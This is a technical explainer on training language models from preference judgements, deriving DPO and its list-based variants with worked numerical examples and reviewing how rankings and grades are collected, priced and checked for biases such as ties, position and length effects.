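# Training language models on ranked, graded and pairwise preferences

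## How a language model is trained on judgements of its answers

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first stage of training, gave the right name but then continued with text about state governors, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

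Developers call this further training post-training, and according to Lambert it now combines three methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training uses judgements of how good answers are, and mostly shapes style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

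Preference training starts from a prompt x, the text that a user sends, and one or more answers y. The policy, written π(y|x), is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. So log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities (natural logarithms throughout), which can be computed exactly for any given answer. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually the one that came out of instruction tuning, and the policy normally starts as a copy of it.

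### High reward, at a price for leaving the reference

Suppose for the moment that someone has a reward function r(x,y), a number for how good y is as an answer to x. Simply maximising it goes wrong. The policy would put all its probability on a top-scoring answer, and since the reward is normally a fitted imitation of human judgement, that answer may well be a text on which the imitation fails. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons, the loss of variety and the drift away from texts on which the reward is accurate, for adding a penalty:

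maximise over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those same answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of the field, still states the general problem this way.

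The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt, put both terms under one average, and divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise over π: E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

Now define a constant for the prompt and a new distribution over answers:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so π* is a proper policy. By its definition, log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β equals log π*(y|x) + log Z(x), and with that substitution the quantity to minimise becomes

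KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If two answers with rewards 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely under the reference policy, the first becomes about 3.3 times as likely as the second when β = 0.5, and about 400 times as likely when β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the requirement of high reward as the evidence.

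Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids using the formula. It repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy a little towards the ones that scored well.

### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

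That leaves the question of where the reward comes from. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, so developers often collect comparisons and infer the numbers. The usual bridge is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each answer has a score, and that

P(y over y' | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / [ exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y')) ] = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y') )

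where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons, however many one collects, cannot settle whether the answers to a prompt are all good or all bad.

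In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model under this assumption before they begin reinforcement learning. For each pair, they minimise −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other. This makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The procedure requires an extra model and new answers throughout training, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

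### Direct Preference Optimization

Their alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), turns the solution of the penalised objective round. Instead of fitting a reward and then searching for the policy that is best for it, one can ask for which reward a given policy would already be the best. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

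The first term is the implicit reward, s(x,y): the score that a policy gives an answer by making it more or less likely than the reference does. Two log-probabilities are enough to compute it. The second term contains the impossible sum, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference:

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = [ s(x,y) + β log Z(x) ] − [ s(x,y') + β log Z(x) ] = s(x,y) − s(x,y')

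The unknown constant cancels. What remains is P(y over y' | x) = σ( s(x,y) − s(x,y') ), a statement about preferences in which only the two policies appear. Putting the policy in training in place of the unknown π*, and fitting it to the observed choices as one would fit a reward model, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l) )

Training averages this over all pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. The substitution does not narrow the range of rewards that the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every answer some probability, any reward function differs from some policy's implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

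A small example with one prompt and four answers illustrates the loss. The grades come from an annotator, the person or model that supplies the judgements. The implicit rewards are those of the policy at some point in training.

| Answer | Grade | Current implicit reward s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.1 |

If β is 0.1, an implicit reward of 0.2 means that the policy makes A e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the reference does. C is exactly as likely as before, and D has become less likely. The policy's order is B, A, C, D, so it has A and B the wrong way round.

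For the pair "A over D", the difference in implicit reward is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554. An untrained policy, identical to the reference, has implicit rewards of zero and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, so training has made some progress on this pair. For "A over B", the difference is −0.3 and the loss is about 0.854.

Each training step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with a strength proportional to σ( s(x,y_l) − s(x,y_w) ). This weight is 0.43 for A over D and 0.57 for A over B, because pairs that the model scores in the wrong order get a stronger push. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that pushes the two probabilities apart without the weight, and on summarisation it produced strings of the word "when". However, the weight does not depend on how far apart the annotator put the answers. "A over B" gets a bigger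 correction than "A over D", even though A and B differ by only 0.1 in grade, which could easily be noise, while A and D differ by 0.6.

The loss also doesn't constrain the overall level of the implicit rewards. If the implicit rewards of A and D both fell by 1, the loss would still be 0.554, although both answers would have become much less likely. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the falling probability of the preferred answer as a well-observed problem with DPO.

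Disagreement among annotators shows what β does in DPO. Suppose that a share p of them prefer answer a to answer b. A perfect fit sets s(x,a) − s(x,b) to log[p/(1−p)], and therefore

π(a|x)/π(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) ] · [ p/(1−p) ]^(1/β)

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the second factor is 2.25. If the reference made b three times as likely as a, the trained policy still produces b more often, even though the majority preferred a. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *KTO* and count it as a weakness of DPO. It could equally be seen as the penalty working as intended, since at β = 0.1 the factor is about 58 and the policy produces a far more often. When all annotators agree, or only one has judged the pair, p/(1−p) is infinite. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the probabilities of the two answers move apart, until the rest of the data counteracts the separation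 or training ends.

The original evidence for DPO is from 2023 and from models of at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. They reported a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for the task. Human raters chose the DPO summary over the PPO one 58% of the time. These gaps are modest, and the case for DPO rested at least as much on its being much simpler to run.

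### Five forms of judgement

Basic DPO trains on pairs of answers, but annotators can supply other kinds of judgement. Song sorts training signals into point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise types. A finer division is useful for choosing a loss, because a good-or-bad label and a grade are both point-wise (each judges a single answer) but carry different information.

| Form | What the annotator supplies | Two answers to the same prompt needed? | Usual assumption about preferences |
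|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answer | "Good" or "bad" for one answer | No | Each answer has a worth of its own, above or below a reference point |
| Preference pair | Which of two answers is better | Yes | Bradley–Terry: one score per answer, and only differences count |
| Ranked list | An order of several answers, best to worst | Yes, two or more | Plackett–Luce: one score per answer, with the order built by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on |
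| Graded answers | A number for each of several answers | Not for giving a grade; yes for losses that contrast the answers | The numbers are rewards on a common scale, so distances between them mean something |
| General preference function | For any two answers, the probability of preferring the first to the second | Yes | No scores; the probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to one |

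Labelled answers are the easiest to collect. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes them as thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals on single answers, which need not share a prompt. Methods for such data keep the implicit reward from DPO but compare it with a reference point instead of with a second answer. By contrast, *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes a general preference function that the training procedure can query for any two answers. It is the only one of the five that allows cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

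Some forms of judgement can be converted into others, but information is lost. The four grades in the example give the ranked list A, B, C, D, and the list gives six pairs. With a chosen cut-off of 0.5, the grades also give two good answers and two bad ones. The grades can't be recovered from any of these results. Knowing that A ranked over D, for example, doesn't tell us that their grades were 0.9 and 0.3. Chen and colleagues point out that grading also scales better, since K answers need K grades but K(K−1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair. Four answers need four grades or six comparisons, and ten answers need 10 grades or 45 comparisons.

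Turning grades into preference probabilities takes a further assumption, because grades have no unit and whoever trains on them has to pick one. Putting the grades of A and D straight into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(0.6), a 65% chance of preferring A. If the annotator had used a scale from 0 to 10 and written 9 and 3, the same formula would give 99.8%.

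## Collecting and checking rankings and grades

A grade of 0.9 means different things depending on whether it comes from a crowd worker, a reward model or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The collection method also determines how many judgements developers can obtain and which errors they should check for before training on them.

### Procedures and datasets

A person who ranks several answers to one prompt has to read the prompt only once. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason human preference data can come as ranked lists, and cites InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets instead contain grades that people gave to separate attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Developers can later choose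 how much weight to give each attribute, a choice annotators make themselves when they rank whole answers.

Language models can also do the grading. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included strong and weak models, and several sizes of the same model, so that a style of writing would not become a reliable sign of quality. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving over a million grades in total. To make the grades more consistent, Cui and colleagues described what each score meant, asked for a reason for each grade, and put all four answers to a prompt in the same request.

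GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score, in a separate request that showed only that answer. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of grade, together with some human data. The model trained on the averaged aspect grades predicted human choices slightly better (71.0% correct against 69.9%). The gap was widest on a dataset that neither model had trained on (65.2% against 62.0%). The aspect grades may have worked better because GPT-4 graded each aspect separately or because it saw all four answers at once, but the experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

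GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but agreement was modest in both cases. On 400 pairs, GPT-4's verdict (win, tie or loss) matched that of an individual student annotator 59.7% of the time. The three students matched each other 55% to 58% of the time, and random verdicts would match 33% of the time.

| Dataset | Content | Annotator | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
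| OpenAssistant | Conversations with an assistant | People | 17,966 |
| WebGPT | Answers based on web search | People | 19,578 |
| OpenAI summarisation | Summaries | People | 92,858 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Conversations with an assistant | People | 118,263 |
| Tülu preference mixture | Mixed prompts | GPT-4 | 273,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Mixed prompts | GPT-4 | 340,025 |

The two largest datasets remain in use. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used the Tülu mixture to test language models as annotators in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained on UltraFeedback prompts in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, although they did the training in 2024.

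### What the judgements cost

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected grades and comparisons of the same answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They paid $150 for 24,600 grades and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or 0.6 cents per grade and 1.3 cents per comparison. Each comparison cost about twice as much as a grade because it took two requests, one for each order of the answers.

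The number of comparisons affects the total cost more than the price of each, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Bansal and colleagues had five answers per prompt. At 2023 model prices, which have since changed, grading all five cost 3 cents and comparing all 10 pairs cost 13 cents. With ten answers, grading would cost 6 cents and comparing all 45 pairs would cost 58 cents. Human judgements were far more expensive. Crowd workers gave 4,000 grades and 2,000 comparisons for $1,000, or about 17 cents each.

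One can skip many of the pairs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked experts to compare Chinese paintings, with 50 paintings and 1,225 possible pairs in each category, and used only 612 of those pairs. In a subsampling test, the ranking from that many pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. For a larger collection, they had a model compare 50 reference pictures with each other and every remaining picture with ten of the references. This took about 31,000 comparisons instead of the 4.5 million needed for all pairs. Skipping pairs saves far fewer comparisons when a prompt has only four or eight answers.

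### From win probabilities to one label per answer

Comparisons do not give each answer a number, and some training losses need one. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the model they wanted to tune. A larger reward model, which they had trained on human choices, then compared all the pairs. If Ψ_ki is the probability that answer k beats answer i, the label of answer k is the average of its row in the matrix:

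ψ_k = (1/K) · Σ_i Ψ_ki

Here is the same calculation for four answers, with invented probabilities and 0.5 for an answer against itself:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.388 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.313 |

A's label is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the list, with A itself included in the draw. The labels keep some information about distance, since A and B get similar labels, both well above C's. But each label depends on the other answers in the list. If the model had produced only C and D, C's label would be 0.55 instead of 0.39. The labels always average 0.5, because the two answers' chances of winning each comparison add up to 1, so four excellent answers can have the same labels as four terrible ones.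 Averaging also hides cycles. If three answers beat each other in a circle, each with probability 0.9, all three get 0.5, as they would in a three-way tie.

When people had ranked answers directly, Liu and colleagues recorded a win as 1 and a loss as 0. These labels are evenly spaced, no matter how close or far apart the annotator thought the answers were.

### What each conversion discards

The opposite conversion, from numbers to ranks, also loses the distances between the numbers. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists labeled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). Both produce the same ranking, so a loss that uses only ranks treats them alike.

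A common shortcut goes further and keeps only the best answer and one of the others at random. In the DPO example, answers A, B, C and D have grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, so the shortcut produces A over B, A over C or A over D with equal probability. It discards two answers and five of the six comparisons, and the remaining pair doesn't show that B is much better than C or D. A third of the time it keeps A over B, which has the smallest difference in grades of the three possible pairs.

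When a threshold turns grades into good-or-bad labels, the labels depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.85 in the same example would move B from the good answers to the bad ones. Tsai and colleagues used a strict rule for the ordinary DPO runs that they compared with Direct Nash Optimization, which has its own minimum margin for pairs. They counted an answer as positive only if its four aspect grades averaged 5, the maximum, and as negative if it averaged at least two points lower than a positive answer to the same prompt. Under this rule, a prompt whose best answer averages 4.75 contributes no pairs, even if its worst answer averages 1.

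Averaging the grades loses some information before anyone sets a threshold, because the average doesn't show which aspect failed. An answer graded 5 on three aspects and 1 on truthfulness has an average of 4, the same as an answer graded 4 on all four.

### Do ratings and rankings agree?

These conversions assume that an annotator who grades one answer above another would also choose it in a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as a third option. Crowd workers did the same for 500 pairs, but 13 people graded and a different 13 compared, so only the model's results come from the same annotator doing both tasks. The table sorts the pairs by whether the order implied by the grades matched the direct comparison.

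| | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs | People, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| "Equal" in one form, a winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues summarise this as disagreement in about 60% of comparisons. Most of the disagreements involve ties, and outright contradictions are much rarer, but agreement is still poor. Given how often each kind of verdict occurred, the two verdicts on a pair would match by chance 38% of the time for the model and 33% for the people. When neither verdict was a tie, both had the same winner in 62% of the model's cases and 66% of the human ones, compared with 50% by chance.

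The pairs were hard to judge because both answers came from the same model and about 80% of the grades were above 4. Pairs with conflicting verdicts tended to have closer grades. In another test, the annotator graded both answers side by side for 500 pairs, and these grades implied a different verdict from the separate grades 58% of the time. Seeing a second answer may therefore matter as much as whether the annotator gives a grade or a preference, although inconsistent grading could explain some of the differences.

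Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found less conflict between scores and comparisons with a stronger annotator, Llama-3.1-70B. Its scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its own comparisons in 23.3% of pairs, again counting a tie by one method and a win by the other as a conflict. They had balanced their data across score levels, which probably made many of the pairs easier to judge than Alpaca's near-equal answers. They reduced the figure to 14.9% by using a finer scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

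Two studies from 2026 had the same people both compare items and grade them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on decisions that European executives face, compared evaluators' explicit rankings with the rankings implied by their rubric scores. The two were positively correlated, and evaluators agreed with themselves more than with each other. In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for grades, and it was still higher for comparisons when they equalised the number of judgements. Their remedy is to order the items by comparisons and set the scale using the few items whose grades the experts agree on. This could also work for chatbot answers, though they are very different from paintings.

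Small differences in grade are unreliable for training. If an annotator grades one answer 5 and another 4 in separate readings, that is poor evidence that they would choose the first over the second. Developers can measure how reliable these differences are by having the same annotator compare a sample of such pairs directly.

### Finding faults in the data

| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
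| Ties | Many answers to the same prompt share a grade, often near the top | Count ties; report agreement with and without them |
| Scale drift | Average grades differ between annotators, or change between batches | Grade a fixed set of answers again at intervals |
| Disagreement | Annotators order the same answers differently | Have several annotators judge a shared sample |
| Missing scores | Prompts have fewer grades than answers, or impossible zeros | Count the grades for each answer; keep gaps as gaps |
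| Position bias | The verdict changes when the answers swap places | Judge both orders |
| Length bias | The longer answer wins unusually often | Pad the losing answer and judge again |
| Self-preference | A model grades its own family's answers higher than other annotators do | Have people or an unrelated model grade the same answers |

**Ties.** Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models grade the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B graded the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of cases, graded the two equally in 42.5%, and graded the rejected answer higher in 7.4%. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1%, but the share of cases in which the rejected answer was graded higher rose to 11.7%.

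The grades were also unstable. When the models graded the same answer ten times with some randomness, even the steadiest gave their most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time. One remedy is to average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 then gives 4.4 every time. This raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points, though it worked badly for some models.

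**Scale drift and disagreement.** Three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had average grades of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so a 4 from the second rater was below that rater's average, and a 3 from the first was above that rater's. If these two had graded different answers to the same prompt, comparing their raw grades could have reversed the preference. Having the same rater grade every answer to a prompt prevents this.

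Correlation is a poor test for this fault because it ignores differences between raters' average grades. The raters' grades had correlations of about 0.17 with each other, suggesting weak agreement, but Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.014. Subtracting each rater's average would not have fixed the problem, since the raters also favoured different systems. Once the analysis accounted for these different preferences, the differences between the eight systems were no longer significant (p = 0.76).

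**Missing scores.** Missing scores do the most harm when software fills them in without warning. If an answer earned 5 on all four aspects but one grade is lost and the program enters zero, its average drops to 3.75. The answer then fails a strict threshold and can even become the rejected answer in a pair. Averaging only the scores that are present is safer for grades, but it distorts win probabilities. In the matrix above, answer C's label would rise from 0.39 to 0.45 if its comparison with A, its strongest opponent, were missing.

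**Position bias.** Bansal and colleagues ran every model comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdict changed. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't distinguish bias from indecision. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) separates them by using texts that people had already rated. Most verdicts that changed with the order were on texts with similar human ratings, where an annotator may have no preference. Changes were less common on pairs that people had rated far apart, but every model had some, and these point to a real difference in judgement. Counting how often each position wins the inconsistent pairs also helps, because a lopsided split suggests bias and an even one suggests indecision.

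**Length bias.** Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer in pairs that four open-weight models had already judged, making it wordier, more assertive or more flattering. The wordier version reversed 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate grades, and the other two changes had nearly the same effect. This favours grading, but grades may have held steady partly because they are less sensitive to differences between answers. On a second dataset, where all answers followed their instructions equally well, the same models gave identical grades in 85% to 93% of cases. Those ties were correct, but many of the ties that Girrbach and colleagues counted were between answers that differed in quality.

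Length bias does not appear in every dataset. In the comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and the answers GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred were slightly shorter than the ones it rejected. But all the answers were short, which left little room for padding.

Detecting self-preference in a model's grades requires comparing them with another annotator's, because the model's own answers may deserve high grades. If GPT-4 graded its own answers 0.8 points above another model's, and people graded them 0.5 points above, the remaining 0.3 would be suspect. UltraFeedback could have this problem because GPT-4 is both its annotator and one of the 17 models that supply the answers.

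A second model can be a worse guide to human judgement than the first. When Cui and colleagues had their tuned model's answers judged again, people gave it an average win rate of 64.3%, GPT-4 gave 67.3%, and Claude 3 Sonnet, from a different company, gave 76.1%. It is therefore worth paying for a sample of human judgements, particularly where the annotator also writes some of the candidates. In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote a gold response to every prompt and then graded it alongside the answers of the model in training, so any bias towards its own writing would affect the preference pairs.

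## Training on ranked lists

There are two ways to train on a whole ranked list instead of a single pair from it. A list loss raises the probability of the ranking as a whole, while a pair loss can be summed over all the pairs that the ranking implies. Both can score answers with DPO's implicit reward, but they correct different mistakes first.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The Bradley–Terry model covers a choice between two answers. Plackett and Luce independently introduced a model for longer rankings, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) recounts. It supposes that a person builds the ranking from the top. The person picks the best of all K answers, with a chance of picking each one that is proportional to exp(r), sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one answer is left. The probability of the ranking y_1, y_2,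 …, y_K is the product over these K−1 choices:

P(y_1 over y_2 over … over y_K | x) = Π_{k=1}^{K−1} exp(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x,y_j))

Ranking two items takes only one choice, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In a longer list, the probability that A ranks above D is still σ( r(x,A) − r(x,D) ), regardless of the other items.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the list version of DPO in an appendix, without experiments. They again put s + β log Z(x) in place of r, and the unknown constant cancels as it did for pairs, which leaves the list likelihood loss:

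L_list = −Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log[ exp(s_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(s_j) ]

The running example has implicit rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.1 for A, B, C and D, so the loss has three terms.

| Choice | Still available | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 0.256 | 1.363 |
| B | B, C, D | 0.464 | 0.768 |
| C | C, D | 0.525 | 0.644 |

The total is about 2.78. An untrained policy finds all 24 possible orders equally likely and has a loss of log 24 ≈ 3.18.

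The model assumes that the odds of ranking one answer above another don't depend on the other answers in the list, but this assumption fails when answers are nearly identical. If the list also contained an exact copy of B, A's chance of coming first would fall from 0.256 to 0.190, even though someone who prefers A to B would presumably also prefer A to the copy. Answers sampled from one policy can be very similar, so this problem can arise in practice.

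### RRHF and PRO use a different score

Two methods from 2023 trained on lists without the implicit reward. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, scored each answer by its average log-probability per token:

p(x,y) = log π(y|x) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. For every pair in the list, their loss adds max(0, p_worse − p_better), which is zero as soon as the order is right, however small the lead. A further term, −log π(y|x) for the top answer, trains the model to imitate it. There is no reference policy.

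RRHF's score can order answers differently from DPO's implicit reward because it measures how predictable a text is under the policy, while the implicit reward measures how much training has changed the text's log-probability. Suppose a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −22 under the reference, and a 40-token answer has −60 and −55. The policy's average log-probabilities per token are −2 and −1.5, so RRHF scores the longer answer higher. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, so DPO scores the shorter one higher.

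*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the list likelihood when the score is the policy's log-probability, with no reference policy and no division by length. This is the right score when the objective rewards variety in the policy's output instead of penalising distance from a reference, so the objective does not keep the policy near its starting point.

RRHF mostly avoided that problem because Yuan and colleagues sampled the answers before training and kept them fixed. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (AnthropicHH), their 7-billion-parameter model got the same average reward as PPO (−1.03), and human raters preferred it in 27% of comparisons and PPO in 25%. When they sampled new answers during training, the reward rose to 0.34, but the model wrote friendly, meaningless strings of thanks. Adding a KL penalty restored reasonable text at a reward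 of −0.86, but training then needed the reference policy again.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, which puts the same average log-probability into the Plackett–Luce formula and adds an imitation term for the top answer. Where a reward model has graded the answers, PRO scales the scores by the gaps in reward, so that a close runner-up is pushed down less than a much worse answer.

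A list likelihood on average log-probabilities works badly without the imitation term or the scaling that PRO adds. In one setting, PRO's average reward on a scale of 0 to 100 was 67.97. Removing either addition changed it by less than half a point, but removing both cut it to 43.16. In another setting, removing both cut it from 58.72 to 32.33.

Liu and colleagues treat PRO and list-form DPO as the same loss in LiPO, their study of ranking losses. Both use the Plackett–Luce formula, but they are identical only if one replaces PRO's score with the implicit reward and drops the imitation term and the scaling. The LiPO results labelled "PRO" are therefore evidence about list-form DPO, and only weak evidence about PRO as Song and colleagues published it. The criticism that PRO ignores the distances between labels applies only to the version without scaling.

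### All pairs, equal or weighted

The alternative to a list likelihood is to apply the DPO loss to every pair and add up the results:

L_pairs = −Σ_{i ranked above j} log σ( s_i − s_j )

In the example this comes to 3.56, compared with 6 · log 2 ≈ 4.16 for an untrained policy. It takes hardly any more computation than the list loss, because both need the log-probability of each answer only once under each model.

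LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

The gain, G = 2^ψ − 1, grows with the answer's label ψ, a number from 0 to 1. The rank discount is D = log(1 + τ), where τ is the answer's position in the list sorted by the policy's implicit rewards. Both come from research on search engines, where a common measure of a ranking is its discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the sum of G/D over the list. A good result adds more to DCG near the top than further down. Swapping answers i and j changes the DCG by Δ_ij.

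With the grades as labels, the gains of A, B, C and D are 0.866, 0.741, 0.320 and 0.231. The policy ranks the responses B, A, C, D, and the values of 1/D for these four positions are 1.443, 0.910, 0.721 and 0.621. The weight is 0.125 × 0.532 ≈ 0.067 for A and B, and 0.510 × 0.821 ≈ 0.419 for B and D. The table compares these weights with σ(s_j − s_i), the weights already in the DPO loss.

| Pair | Lead in implicit reward | DPO weight | Lambda weight | Product |
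|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.3 | 0.574 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| A over C | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| A over D | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.183 | 0.078 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.304 | 0.115 |
| B over D | 0.6 | 0.354 | 0.419 | 0.148 |
| C over D | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The weight is supposed to measure what a swap would do to the policy's current order, so the ranks come from the policy's own scores, even though that order is partly wrong and the correct one is available. Ranks from the labels would fix the weights throughout training at 0.522 for A over D and 0.147 for B over D, which are the values of swaps in an order that the policy hasn't reached. With ranks from the policy's scores, the weights change to these values once A overtakes B. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work on search, in which ranks from the model's current scores made DCG, which jumps whenever two items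 trade places, easier to optimise.

### What each loss changes first

The gradient of a loss shows how strongly the loss pushes each implicit reward up or down. The next table gives each answer's share of the upward or downward push in the example, assuming the four scores can move independently.

| Answer | List likelihood | All pairs, equal weights | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up, 80% | up, 90% | up, 42% |
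| B | up, 20% | up, 10% | up, 58% |
| C | down, 2% | down, 22% | down, 41% |
| D | down, 98% | down, 78% | down, 59% |

The list likelihood and the unweighted sum over pairs both mainly raise A and lower D, and they start to close the gap by which B wrongly leads A. LiPO-λ's first step raises B more than A, which slightly widens that gap. It mostly separates the two good answers from the two bad ones, because correcting the order of A and B would raise the DCG only from 2.23 to 2.30. As C and D fall, the updates from their pairs shrink, and the small correction for A and B gradually becomes the main one left. If RRHF's ranking term used these same scores, it would act only on A and B, the one pair out of order.

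The best method depends on whether the difference of 0.1 between A and B is real. If it is noise, LiPO-λ is right to give that pair little weight. However, its weights are only as informative as the labels. If the labels came from a ranking without scores, and so were evenly spaced, the weight for A and B would more than double, to 0.155.

### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues compared these losses on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on AnthropicHH conversations. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, which was small even for 2024. A ranking model with 11 billion parameters labeled the eight answers to each prompt. Its labels matched people's preferences on 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of conversation pairs.

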